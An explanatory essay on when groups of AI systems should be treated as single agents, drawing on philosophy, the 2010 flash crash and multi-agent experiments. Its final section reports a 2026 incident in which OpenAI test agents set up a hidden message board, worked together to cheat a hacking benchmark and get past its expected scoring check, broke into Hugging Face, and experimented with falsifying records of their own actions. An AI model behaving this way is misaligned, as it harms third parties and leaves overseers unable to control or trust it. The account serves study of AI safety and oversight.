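# The costs of seeing too much or too little agency in groups of AI systems

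## What it means to attribute agency to a group of AI systems

To attribute agency to a group of AI systems is to describe the group itself, and not only the programs in it, as having goals and acting on them. People often talk about companies and states this way, as when they say that a firm wants a bigger share of the market or a government fears an invasion. They now talk about software this way too, because developers increasingly run many AI programs together that exchange messages and divide up work. The description fits some groups and not others. An observer can mistake a collection of separate programs for one agent, or fail to notice that a group is acting as one, and the two mistakes lead people to act wrongly in different ways.

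A stock market crash shows the mistake of seeing too much agency. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones average fell by about 1,000 points, then recovered more than half of the loss within minutes. *No Cyberattack on Wall Street* (CircleID, 2010) collected explanations that circulated that week, including a typing error, a warning from Wall Street to Congress not to regulate too hard, and a cyberattack. The last two suppose that somebody meant prices to fall. Officials looked for signs of intent early on, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that the inquiry had found no evidence of hackers or cyber terrorists (*Days later, mystery still shrouds stock market's 'flash crash'*, The Christian Science Monitor).

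The regulators' eventual account, which *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quotes at length, involves no attacker. A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that in one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more. Because the fund's program sold in proportion to volume, this trading would have sped up its selling. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices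 steadied and soon began to rise.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined transaction records for every account in that market on the day of the crash and the three days before. When prices fell, the slower intermediaries changed their pattern of buying and selling relative to price, but the high-frequency traders, who were the busiest participants, did not. Their unchanged behavior makes it hard to find a purpose in the crash.

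Someone who believed the crash was an attack would have hunted for an intruder and hardened the exchanges' networks, but left alone the trading rules through which the programs drove one another's trades. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, instead wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that the remedies to look at were circuit breakers and other "time-outs". The trader Navinder Sarao later admitted manipulating E-mini prices on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). But that was one person acting on purpose within the market, and prosecuting Sarao does nothing about a selling program that ignores price.

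Seeing too little agency in a group of AI systems may lead people to fix faults one by one and miss their common cause. Suppose a company runs a few hundred AI programs on separate jobs, and over a weekend its engineers log some odd events. One program has read a folder unrelated to its job, another has left a file of notes on a shared disk, and a third has run a command that makes sense only in light of those notes. Each event looks like a fault, so the engineers tighten a permission, delete the file and restart the third program. But if the programs were working together towards some result, the shared disk and the common plan are still there, and other programs will do similar things next week. This example is invented, but in July 2026 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

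### Groups of AI systems

Engineers call a program an AI agent if it can do things like open files, run commands or buy a cinema ticket, as well as produce text. Most of these programs now run on a large language model. Calling them agents in this sense leaves open whether any of them, or a group of them, is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

Groups of AI systems can be arranged in several ways. The simplest is many copies of one model running at once. Copies share everything the model learned in training and differ only in their instructions and in what each has encountered since it started. They can therefore make the same choice without communicating, which can look like coordination to an observer. In a team with assigned roles, a designer makes one agent the planner, another the programmer and another the reviewer, and decides who hands work to whom. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai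 and Railton, 2025) describes such systems, in which specialised agents communicate, delegate tasks and give each other feedback, as a prominent direction of current research. An open population has no overall designer. Its members belong to different owners and meet because they use the same market, website or code repository. The trading programs of 2010 were an early example, though they were far simpler than systems that run on language models.

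The term *AI collective* covers all of these and any other set of interacting AI systems, whether or not the set is itself an agent. A *group agent* is a collective that has goals and representations of its own and acts on them. An *aggregate* is a collective whose joint behaviour is only the combined result of its members' separate behaviour. Neither the way the systems are arranged nor the fact that their joint behaviour is surprising determines which kind a collective is. Chai and Railton point out that interacting agents can produce effects that never appear when testers examine them one at a time. This is true of group agents, but also of the 2010 crash, which emerged from interaction and served no collective goal.

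### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. An agent must have states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it by encoding how it would like the world to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. These conditions are fairly easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, checks the dust and switches itself on when the level rises meets each one to a small degree, and Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent, so long as one remembers how small that degree is. A speck of dust blowing across the same floor might follow the same path without meeting any of the conditions.

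The conditions don't require a brain or a single body, and List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that organisations such as firms, courts and states can meet them. List defends taking this literally, rather than treating "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as short for saying that its managers or shareholders intend it. He argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists model the firm as a profit-maximiser, for example, and students of the Cold War model the two superpowers as players in a game. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has the property, so there is provisional reason to think that some groups really are agents.

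This argument supports treating a group as an agent only when that is needed to explain something. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because calling them one explains nothing. Cooperation isn't enough either. In List's view, the individuals are still the agents when workers strike or villagers provide a public good together. A discussion on Minds Online, a philosophy site, borrows a case from John Searle in which people in a park think it is about to rain, want to stay dry, and all run under the gazebo. "They ran for shelter" sums up what each person believed, wanted and did, so adding a group mind would explain nothing more.

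The argument is also easier to challenge for software than for firms. No economist can read every thought in a company, but an engineer may have a full log of every message in an AI collective. The engineer might say that the log explains everything without mentioning group goals. In practice, people can predict very little from a log of several million lines until they find a shorter description of what is going on, and that description may well mention a goal. Whether that makes the goal indispensable or only convenient is open to dispute.

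A group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three programs review a piece of code against three checks, and the code is to be released only if it passes all three. The first program judges that the code fails only the first check, the second that it fails only the second, and the third that it fails only the third. Each program on its own would hold the code back. But every check gets two votes out of three, so a group that votes check by check releases the code. List and Pettit's more general formal results show that, under fairly weak assumptions, a group cannot in general have consistent views if it forms its view on each question from its members' views on that question alone. The group's views still depend on its members' views, but on the whole pattern of them across questions. The example shows only how a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, since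 three programs and a voting rule do not yet make a group agent.

Pettit also asks how to tell real group agents from pretenders, which people speak of as agents but which don't function as agents. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of the individual members, the authorising of a voice to speak for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The voting case suggests why a voice needs constructing, since counting opinions can leave a group contradicting itself. For AI collectives, flexibility probably matters most. A group with a purpose finds other means to the same result when something blocks the old ones. Formal tests of group agency are meant to make such judgements exact. The elements that concern a voice fit parliaments and companies better than software. A collective of programs might steer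 quite effectively towards an outcome with nobody to speak for it, so an observer who relied on finding a spokesperson would overlook its agency.

List draws a parallel between corporations and AI systems, since both can be agents without being individual humans. List suggests that a group agent is in effect an artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware, just as a robot runs on electronic hardware and an animal on biological hardware. An AI collective would fit both categories, because it is an organisation whose members are software. List's paper mostly compares single AI systems with human organisations, and List observes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have typically paid more attention to how agents interact than to whether the group itself becomes an agent. The parallel is limited because people make up a company, so what it does depends on what they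 do from day to day. People usually only design and start an AI system, and the same would be true of an AI collective.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's more practical test uses the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that a thing has beliefs and goals and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. He counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. A volcano does not qualify, because attributing beliefs and desires to it would add nothing to the predictions we can make from physics.

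In the crash, treating the programs as followers of fixed rules gives a better forecast than supposing that the market, or somebody behind it, wanted prices down. If either had wanted that, a five-second halt should have made little difference, and prices should have kept falling afterwards, but they steadied. By then the market lacked buyers (fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buying orders remained), and the halt gave traders time to enter new orders. Some individual shares went on collapsing after the halt, so a believer in the attack might reply that the attacker had moved on to easier targets. The regulators had a plainer explanation, in which customers' standing orders to sell once a price dropped met very few buyers. The reply also changes the attacker's goal after the event, and a goal that can be changed to fit any result can't be used to predict one.

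Dennett and List disagree about what it shows when the intentional stance predicts a system well. For Dennett, to be an agent is to be predictable in this way. List treats such predictability as good but fallible evidence that the three conditions hold. For example, if a hundred programs all follow one hidden script, an observer might predict them very well as a single agent, even though the only goals involved are those of the person who wrote the script.

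### What the word "agent" does not settle

People who argue over whether an AI system is an agent often mean different things by "agent". They may mean that it pursues goals, that it is conscious, that it resembles a human being, or that it can fairly be blamed for what it does. A system can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

Consciousness here means having experiences. List thinks that it arises only in systems with very dense internal feedback, of the kind neuroscientists find in the mammalian cortex, and that companies and present AI systems therefore lack it. This theory is contested, but the distinction between agency and consciousness doesn't depend on it. Observers can study from the outside what a system represents and which outcomes it steers towards without knowing whether it feels anything.

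Moral responsibility requires more than agency. According to List, the agent must also be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information those judgements require, and control its choice. Most animals are agents but don't meet the first of these conditions. A group of AI systems might also fail to meet it, even while pursuing a goal very persistently.

Human-likeness is the easiest of these to notice and probably the worst guide to agency. Programs trained on human writing will mention "our plan" whether or not there is one, while a group that coordinates through small changes to a shared file doesn't look like an agent at all. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium in Montreal where the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce the patterns of agents' speech without having beliefs or desires,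 and that the more immediate danger is people trusting them as if they did. Another speaker, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, presented research suggesting that making a system more transparent can sometimes strengthen the impression that there is a reasoning mind behind it.

An AI collective could therefore have agency without experience, a human manner or responsibility. Some philosophers reject this notion of agency as too thin. At the same symposium, Xabier Barandiaran held that outcomes must matter to a genuine agent, which keeps itself going by interacting with its surroundings, as organisms do and current AI does not. If he is right and his view also applies to groups, every attribution of agency to a present-day AI collective is mistaken, and there is no agency in these collectives to overlook. The engineers with the shared disk would still have the same problem, but they would need another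 word for it. They would be better served by Tegan Maharaj's position at the symposium that what matters for safety and governance is goal-directedness, long-term planning, flexibility and direct effect on the world, all of which come in degrees and none of which needs consciousness.

### The two errors and the four outcomes

*Over-attribution* is crediting a collective with agency it lacks, or with a richer kind of agency than it has. *Under-attribution* is denying or overlooking agency that a collective has. If the only question is whether there is a group agent at all, four outcomes are possible.

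| | Observers treat it as a group agent | Observers treat it as an aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a group agent** | Correct. They ask what it steers towards and act on the group as a whole. | Under-attribution. They repair the members one at a time and the common plan survives. |
| **It is an aggregate** | Over-attribution. They look for a purpose or a culprit and leave the rules of interaction alone. | Correct. They change the rules of interaction, for instance with a trading pause. |

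Observers decide how much agency to attribute to a group of AI systems, but they can't directly see how much it has. They have to infer that from its behaviour, its logs and whatever they know about how it works.

People can also correctly identify a group agent but misjudge how rich its agency is. Jeff Sebo, another of the symposium's speakers, distinguished minimal agency, which is adaptive behaviour directed at a goal, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Suppose a collective only shifts work between servers to keep the load even, and restores the balance whenever something upsets it. Operators who expect it to weigh a warning or recognise when an exception makes sense are attributing too much agency to it, even though it does pursue a goal.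 Operators attribute too little when they assume that a collective that plans several steps ahead merely reacts, and so leave a loophole that only a planner could exploit.

People can also be wrong about a group's goal even when they are right about everything else. Suppose a team of purchasing agents keeps buying spare computing time. Its owners correctly conclude that the team is acting as one, decide that it is trying to expand, and cap its budget. If the team is actually trying to finish a job by a deadline, the cap may only lead it to look for computing time it doesn't have to pay for, whereas moving the deadline would have stopped the buying.

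## When an attribution of group agency is mistaken

The owners of the purchasing team could discover from its behaviour that they had its goal wrong. It is harder to say what would show that they were wrong to treat the team as one agent. An attribution of agency can be mistaken only if something would make it correct, and people who write about agency disagree about what would.

### Three standards

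Realists such as List think that a group is an agent if it has the right internal organisation, whatever observers make of it. For a realist, over-attribution means crediting a group with goals when nothing in its workings functions as a goal. It would be over-attribution to credit the hundred programs that follow one hidden script with a shared goal, however well an observer predicts them. Under-attribution means failing to recognise a group that does have the right organisation as an agent. Everybody could make that mistake at once, for instance about a group that has not yet had occasion to show its goals. It is hard to know where in a group to look for goals. If the members of an AI collective all read and update one file of targets, the file may hold the group's goals, or separate agents may just be using it to share information.

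Interpretivists such as Dennett think that being an agent consists in being predictable as one. List counts Deborah Tollefsen as a defender of this view, and she argues in *Groups as Agents* that we should treat certain groups as agents. Jan Kulveit applies the view to AI safety in *Hierarchical Agency* by asking whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. He concedes that there is no satisfactory answer yet to what separates a real "superagent" from several agents in the same place. On the interpretivist view, we over-attribute agency when we describe a group as one agent although describing its parts separately would predict better, and we under-attribute it when we describe only the parts although the one-agent description would predict better. A whole community can be wrong on this view too, because the standard is how well the descriptions would predict. The comparison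 has to take the effort of predicting into account, because someone with unlimited computing power could predict any collective from its parts.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) doubt that agency is a property we can be right or wrong about. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that it is a status people grant and withhold in their dealings with one another, and they quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Some of their evidence comes from grammar. Speakers of languages such as Samoan can mark the word for "boy" differently when the boy throws a rock than when he falls, which gives listeners clues about whom the speaker regards as a doer. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people came to treat a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

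Even if agency is a social practice, an observer can misreport that practice. If a marketplace bills and bans the bots in a team individually, for example, it would be false to say that the marketplace treats the team as a single trader. Over-attribution would mean acting as if a group had a status that nobody has granted it, and under-attribution would mean ignoring a status that law or custom has given it. Timaite and Castelle write about single AI models, but their account fits companies well, since the law decides when a company can own property or be sued.

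This view is strongest on questions about who is responsible for what, which no measurement of a system could settle alone. It gives little help to the engineers with the shared disk, because their programs would keep following the common plan even if the whole industry agreed to treat them as separate faults. For prediction and control, the standard has to be either realist or interpretivist, and a recent interpretivist account is precise enough to test.

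### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, credit a group with agency when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. They do not claim that this is all there is to agency. They start from a causal model made up of decisions, chance events and payoffs, each with a mechanism, which is the rule that produces its value. The mechanism for a decision is the decision-maker's policy. An experimenter can intervene on the mechanisms, for instance by changing a player's payoffs. A decision-maker counts as an agent with a particular utility function (a score for every outcome) if its policy is always what game theorists call a best response, meaning that it gives the highest expected score available whatever the other mechanisms are.

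Testing whether a group is a collective agent requires two models, a detailed one of its members and a simple one with a single agent in their place. One translation turns events among the members into events at group level, and another does the same for interventions. Suppose an experimenter changes something about the members, lets things settle and translates the result to group level. Translating the change first and then applying it to the simple model must give the same result. The results must also match when nobody changes anything. If they always match, the simple model is a valid abstraction, and if its single agent is rational, the group is a collective agent. This is a harder test than forecasting the behaviour of a group left alone, because an observer can get such forecasts right for the wrong reasons.

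Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to actor-critic systems, a common machine learning design in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction, not the reward itself, and the critic's payoff depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The system as a whole seems to pursue reward, although neither part is trying to get it.

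Suppose an action leads to either state 0 or state 1, where the chance of reward is r₀ and r₁ respectively. If the action leads to state 1 with probability s, the critic's most accurate prediction is r₀(1 − s) + r₁s, which is the expected reward. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, which is also the one with the higher expected reward. For example, suppose reward is 10% likely in state 0 and 90% likely in state 1, and that going left leads to state 1 20% of the time and going right 70% of the time. The critic predicts 0.26 for left and 0.66 for right, so the actor goes right. If an experimenter swaps the two reward chances, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor goes left. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of these probabilities.

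This settles a puzzle from earlier work. A standard check of the two parts suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state, although the system as a whole seems to have one. The one-agent model shows this incentive clearly, because the state affects the reward. But the translation only justifies treating the pair as one agent under changes to the action, the state and the reward, not under changes to the critic. If somebody corrupted the critic so that it rated bad actions highly, the actor would follow those ratings, and the model of a single reward-seeker would predict the wrong choice.

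### Agents that are agents only trivially

If an agent is anything whose behavior maximizes some utility function, then without further restriction everything is an agent. For example, a falling rock can be assigned a utility function that scores every outcome 5. Whatever the rock does earns the highest available score, so it counts as perfectly rational. This description makes no false predictions because it rules nothing out. An observer who is free to choose any utility function can therefore never be shown to have attributed too much agency.

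Jørgensen and colleagues respond by defining a *non-trivial* agent as one that behaves differently in at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This excludes the rock, which falls in the same way whatever anyone stands to gain from it. But the definition still includes things whose behaviour varies pointlessly with their surroundings, because any behaviour maximises a score that is always the same. A reviewer's comment on Kulveit's post contains a stricter rule, under which a choice reveals a goal only if it is the single best choice for that goal. This excludes constant scores, which make all choices equally good. The rule also distinguishes a group's goals from those of its members. Two people who each toss a coin to decide their move in a guessing game may each have a good reason to do so, if they expect the other to exploit anything predictable. But no preference about the results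 would make tossing coins better for the pair than every fixed pair of moves, so under this rule the pair has no goal of its own.

An engineer can also sometimes rule out non-trivial agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are, provided that the simple model keeps all the detail of what the group responds to. If no member's policy changes, the combination of their policies doesn't change either, but a non-trivial agent's policy has to change. A fixed policy can still produce different actions. In 2010, the fund's selling program sold more contracts as trading volume rose, but its policy was to sell 9% of volume throughout.

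Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help check safety methods that depend on AI systems not joining forces. In debate, for example, two systems argue against each other, and the method may fail if they collude. But the proposition applies only to members that don't adapt, and supports no conclusion about members that do. It is not obvious whether language models adapt in the relevant sense. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but they change what they do in response to what they read. Whether that counts as a new policy or the same policy with new input depends on how one models them.

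Sharing a goal is not enough to make two agents into one. In another example from the same paper, two players receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick option 1. Two separate players can get stuck on option 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model then gives wrong predictions, even though the players want the same thing. If each player instead assumes that the other will respond sensibly, both pick option 1 and the one-agent model becomes valid. An observer who knows only what the players want cannot tell whether the one-agent model is valid.

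### Five countries as five agents

Exact agreement between models is rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a one-agent model fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen benefits from pollution in their own country, but is also harmed by it in two ways: one harm rises with the square of their country's pollution, the other with the square of the world total. Each country sets its pollution level by a vote. The researchers then made pollution less attractive to individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with preferences of the same form as a citizen's.

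The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate shifts in citizens' preferences into shifts in a country's preferences, then tested it on 500 more. The baseline forecast was that pollution would stay where it was before the change, or at its average level under the random rule. The errors below are average errors in the predicted pollution level, summed over the five countries.

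| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error of agent model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Citizens state their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

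The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. Under that rule, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' scores. This sum has the same form as the score the experimenters gave to a country, so the agent model is exactly right and the remaining error comes from the learning. The median voting result is more informative, because a country of median voters was not guaranteed to behave like one agent with preferences of that form, but it very nearly did.

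The failure under the random dictator is harder to interpret. A country whose policy depends on a random draw has no settled preference, so predicting its behavior as if it had one would be over-attribution. But Jørgensen and colleagues take the large errors to show how hard it is to learn a translation for this rule, and a better translation might exist. A bad fit is evidence against the particular agent model tested, but the group might still be an agent of some other kind. Jørgensen and colleagues also intended the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism, so the percentages are not evidence about real countries or groups of language models.

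### Looking for structure in groups of language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested real language models, using a measure of organisation instead of a model with goals. Each agent in a group of ten proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so they do better if some adjust while others hold back.

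Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions, mainly with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The plain version only explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range each time. The persona version also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third version kept the characters and told agents to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement those. Riedl calls this version the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychologists' term for working out what others think.

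The test checks for *synergy*, which is information that several things carry together but none carries alone. For example, if two switches control one hall light, you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both. One of Riedl's measures starts with how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, then subtracts the sum of how well each of the ten members' guesses predicts that next error. A positive result means the whole carries information that the separate members don't. Another measures synergy between pairs of agents. Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled to break up any coordination between agents.

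Groups in all three conditions showed synergy on the main measure, but only the theory-of-mind groups were stable. In those groups, what any three members did in one round helped predict the group's next error, whereas in the other conditions it predicted almost nothing. Riedl concludes that instructions can turn a mere aggregate into a higher-order collective. However, the theory-of-mind groups did not hit the target significantly more often. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy (information that members share) predicted success on its own, but the two together did. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging back and forth.

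The evidence supports claims about conditions much better than claims about any one group. On the main measure, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than expected by chance. The strong result comes from pooling the groups. On the pairwise measure, the share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with theory of mind. An operator judging one AI collective would often get no clear answer. The results also depend on how the analyst prepares the data. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bands instead of two and removed simple time trends, the pairwise measure found synergy in the plain and persona groups but not in the theory-of-mind groups. When Riedl compared the groups with imaginary agents that mechanically halve the range, only the theory-of-mind groups passed. Riedl regards this comparison as the stricter one, but an analyst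 who ran only the other would have reported the opposite. Riedl also notes that the study covers a single game and that the pairwise measure misses synergy among more than two agents.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and over what timescale, or how to measure redundancy. Researchers have to justify those choices and check whether the answer holds under different ones.

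Even a perfect measure of synergy would not measure agency. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, since it also appears in simple processes such as the spread of a contagion. Someone who took it as proof of a group agent would therefore see too much agency. They could also see too little if they took the absence of synergy as proof that there was no group agent. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can only supply redundant information, so a hundred identical copies of a model might all push towards one outcome, and replace any copy that failed, while scoring zero for synergy. For a realist, Riedl's test is useful evidence about whether a group is organised at all, but finding a goal takes a different kind of experiment.

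### Ten purchasing agents

Suppose ten purchasing agents each spend $100 a day on computing time, and an engineer switches one off. If the team's daily spending drops from $1,000 to $900 and stays there, the team looks like an aggregate of agents acting separately. If spending returns to $1,000, the team seems to be aiming for that total.

Neither result is conclusive. A team that spends $900 may be steering towards a goal other than a level of spending, such as finishing a job that nine agents can manage. A team that returns to $1,000 may not be steering at all. The supplier might have only $1,000 worth of computing time to sell each day, and sell all of it regardless of who is buying. The engineer can check for this by raising the supply and seeing whether spending rises too.

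A harder problem is that each agent might be tracking the total by itself. Suppose every agent can see what the team has spent, wants the figure to be $1,000, and makes up any shortfall it finds. The total recovers when one agent disappears, but an engineer could find the target by reading a single agent's instructions. A *collective goal* here means an outcome that a collective steers towards and that cannot be found by examining its members' goals one by one. The agents in this team share a goal, but it is not a collective goal in that sense.

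The account of Jørgensen and colleagues does not distinguish the purchasing team from the actor-critic system. If each agent in the team wants total spending of $1,000 and responds as well as it can to the others, the only stable total is $1,000, whether there are ten agents or nine. A single buyer with the same target would also spend $1,000. Modeling the team as one buyer is therefore a valid abstraction for the total, but it doesn't determine how much each agent spends, since nine agents could spend about $111 each, or one could spend $200 and the rest $100 each. In the actor-critic system, by contrast, the whole pursues a goal that neither part pursues. An interpretivist may accept both as agents. List would probably compare the purchasing team to his striking workers and attribute agency only to its members. Philosophers still debate whether individual agency is enough to explain acting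 together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* surveys that debate.

More experiments can at least show where the tracking happens. One clue is how the total recovers. If nine agents each notice a $100 gap and each fill it alone, spending jumps to $1,800, the same trouble Riedl's groups had with their hidden number. A smooth return to $1,000 means something is dividing up the work. It could be a rule somebody wrote into every agent, a leader among them, or roles the agents worked out. Jørgensen and colleagues model only where things settle, so this clue would not show up in their account.

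The engineer could also hide the total from one agent. If that agent keeps spending $100 while the others adjust, the others were probably each watching the total. If hiding it from one agent stops the whole team from adjusting, that agent was giving the orders. The best evidence for a collective goal would be a team that still returned to $1,000 when no member could see the total or had been told of a target. This could happen if each agent responded only to what two neighbours had bought.

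Similarly, language models may express the same opinion because they influence one another, or because they are much the same model and inclined to agree with anybody. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes disturbing the group to test which explanation is right, and measuring how far an agent shifts its stated opinion towards a neighbour's. This influence has to be measured in the group's actual kind of interaction, because results from a simpler setting may not carry over to an agent with several neighbours.

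The source of the tracking matters for repairs even when it doesn't affect the forecast. If each purchasing agent has the target, an engineer has to change every agent, and any that are missed may keep making up the shortfall. If the target depends on how the agents respond to one another, changing individual agents' instructions may do nothing, and the engineer has to change the connections between them.

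### Borderline cases

Now suppose the total climbs from $900 to $960 and stops. Two engineers have run every experiment they can think of and agree on all the results, but one calls the team a weak group agent and the other calls it an aggregate whose members react to each other a little. Neither is mistaken, because they are using slightly different cut-offs for the word "agent", as people do with "tall" or "bald", and another experiment would not settle the matter.

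Each standard leaves room for such cases. A group can have part of the organisation that a realist looks for, such as a clear target that only some members ever consult. A one-agent model can predict the effects of some interventions and fail on others, as it would with a corrupted critic. Its accuracy is also a matter of degree, and the simulation provides no basis for deciding whether a country stops being an agent at an 88.6% improvement, at 50% or at zero. Timaite and Castelle reject talk of more and less agency, but practices can also be unsettled. For example, a marketplace might bill a team of bots as one customer but ban them one at a time.

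This kind of disagreement differs from not knowing the facts. Before the engineer switches an agent off, two people can disagree about whether the total will recover, and one of them will turn out to be wrong. People can also be wrong about degree. If the team stops at $960, anyone who expected it to make up the whole loss has over-attributed agency, and anyone who expected it to stay at $900 has under-attributed it, whatever word they use. The sensible place to draw the line for a practical purpose depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

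The line is especially hard to draw for copies of a model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents' actions, discusses whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Seventeen copies that have just started on the same task have nearly the same bundle. After a week of separate work, they may have different beliefs and goals, and there may have been no exact moment when one agent became seventeen.

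## The Hugging Face incident described as one agent and as many

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Observers have since described the agents both as a single actor and as a crowd. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They studied the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the running notes in which a model reasons before it acts. These notes can show what an agent was aiming at, but not whether it felt anything.

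### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

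Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its programs, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help by creating a folder in the store with the request as its name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

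The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

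The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, hoping to find clues about the scorer there. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into parts of its systems, and some also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. Early on 11 July, one agent announced a way in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

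### Evidence that the group acted as one

Projects on the board continued after the agents that started them had stopped. Each agent could run only until it had used up its budget. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 founded the board, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished work. This successor handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When Wijk and colleagues traced 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that began with the successor.

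In one project, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked. They normally could not, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. One agent suggested leaving something behind that would send a message to the board once scoring began, but removed its own version minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. Several others tried the idea, and interest faded. Later the successor revived the project, put a series of agents in charge of it and had them recruit volunteers that were near the end of their runs. On 11 July one recruit, with technical help from several other agents, got a message back that contained the start of the command used to run the scorer. The recruit could not use this information because its run was over.

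The agents also developed rules for working together, which people don't need when each is just running for the same gazebo in the rain. An agent could use HOLD to ask others to pause or VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a shared file or job. One team kept a shared file that only its owner could write to. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the file alone. In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It put the idea to the board, and dropped it after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

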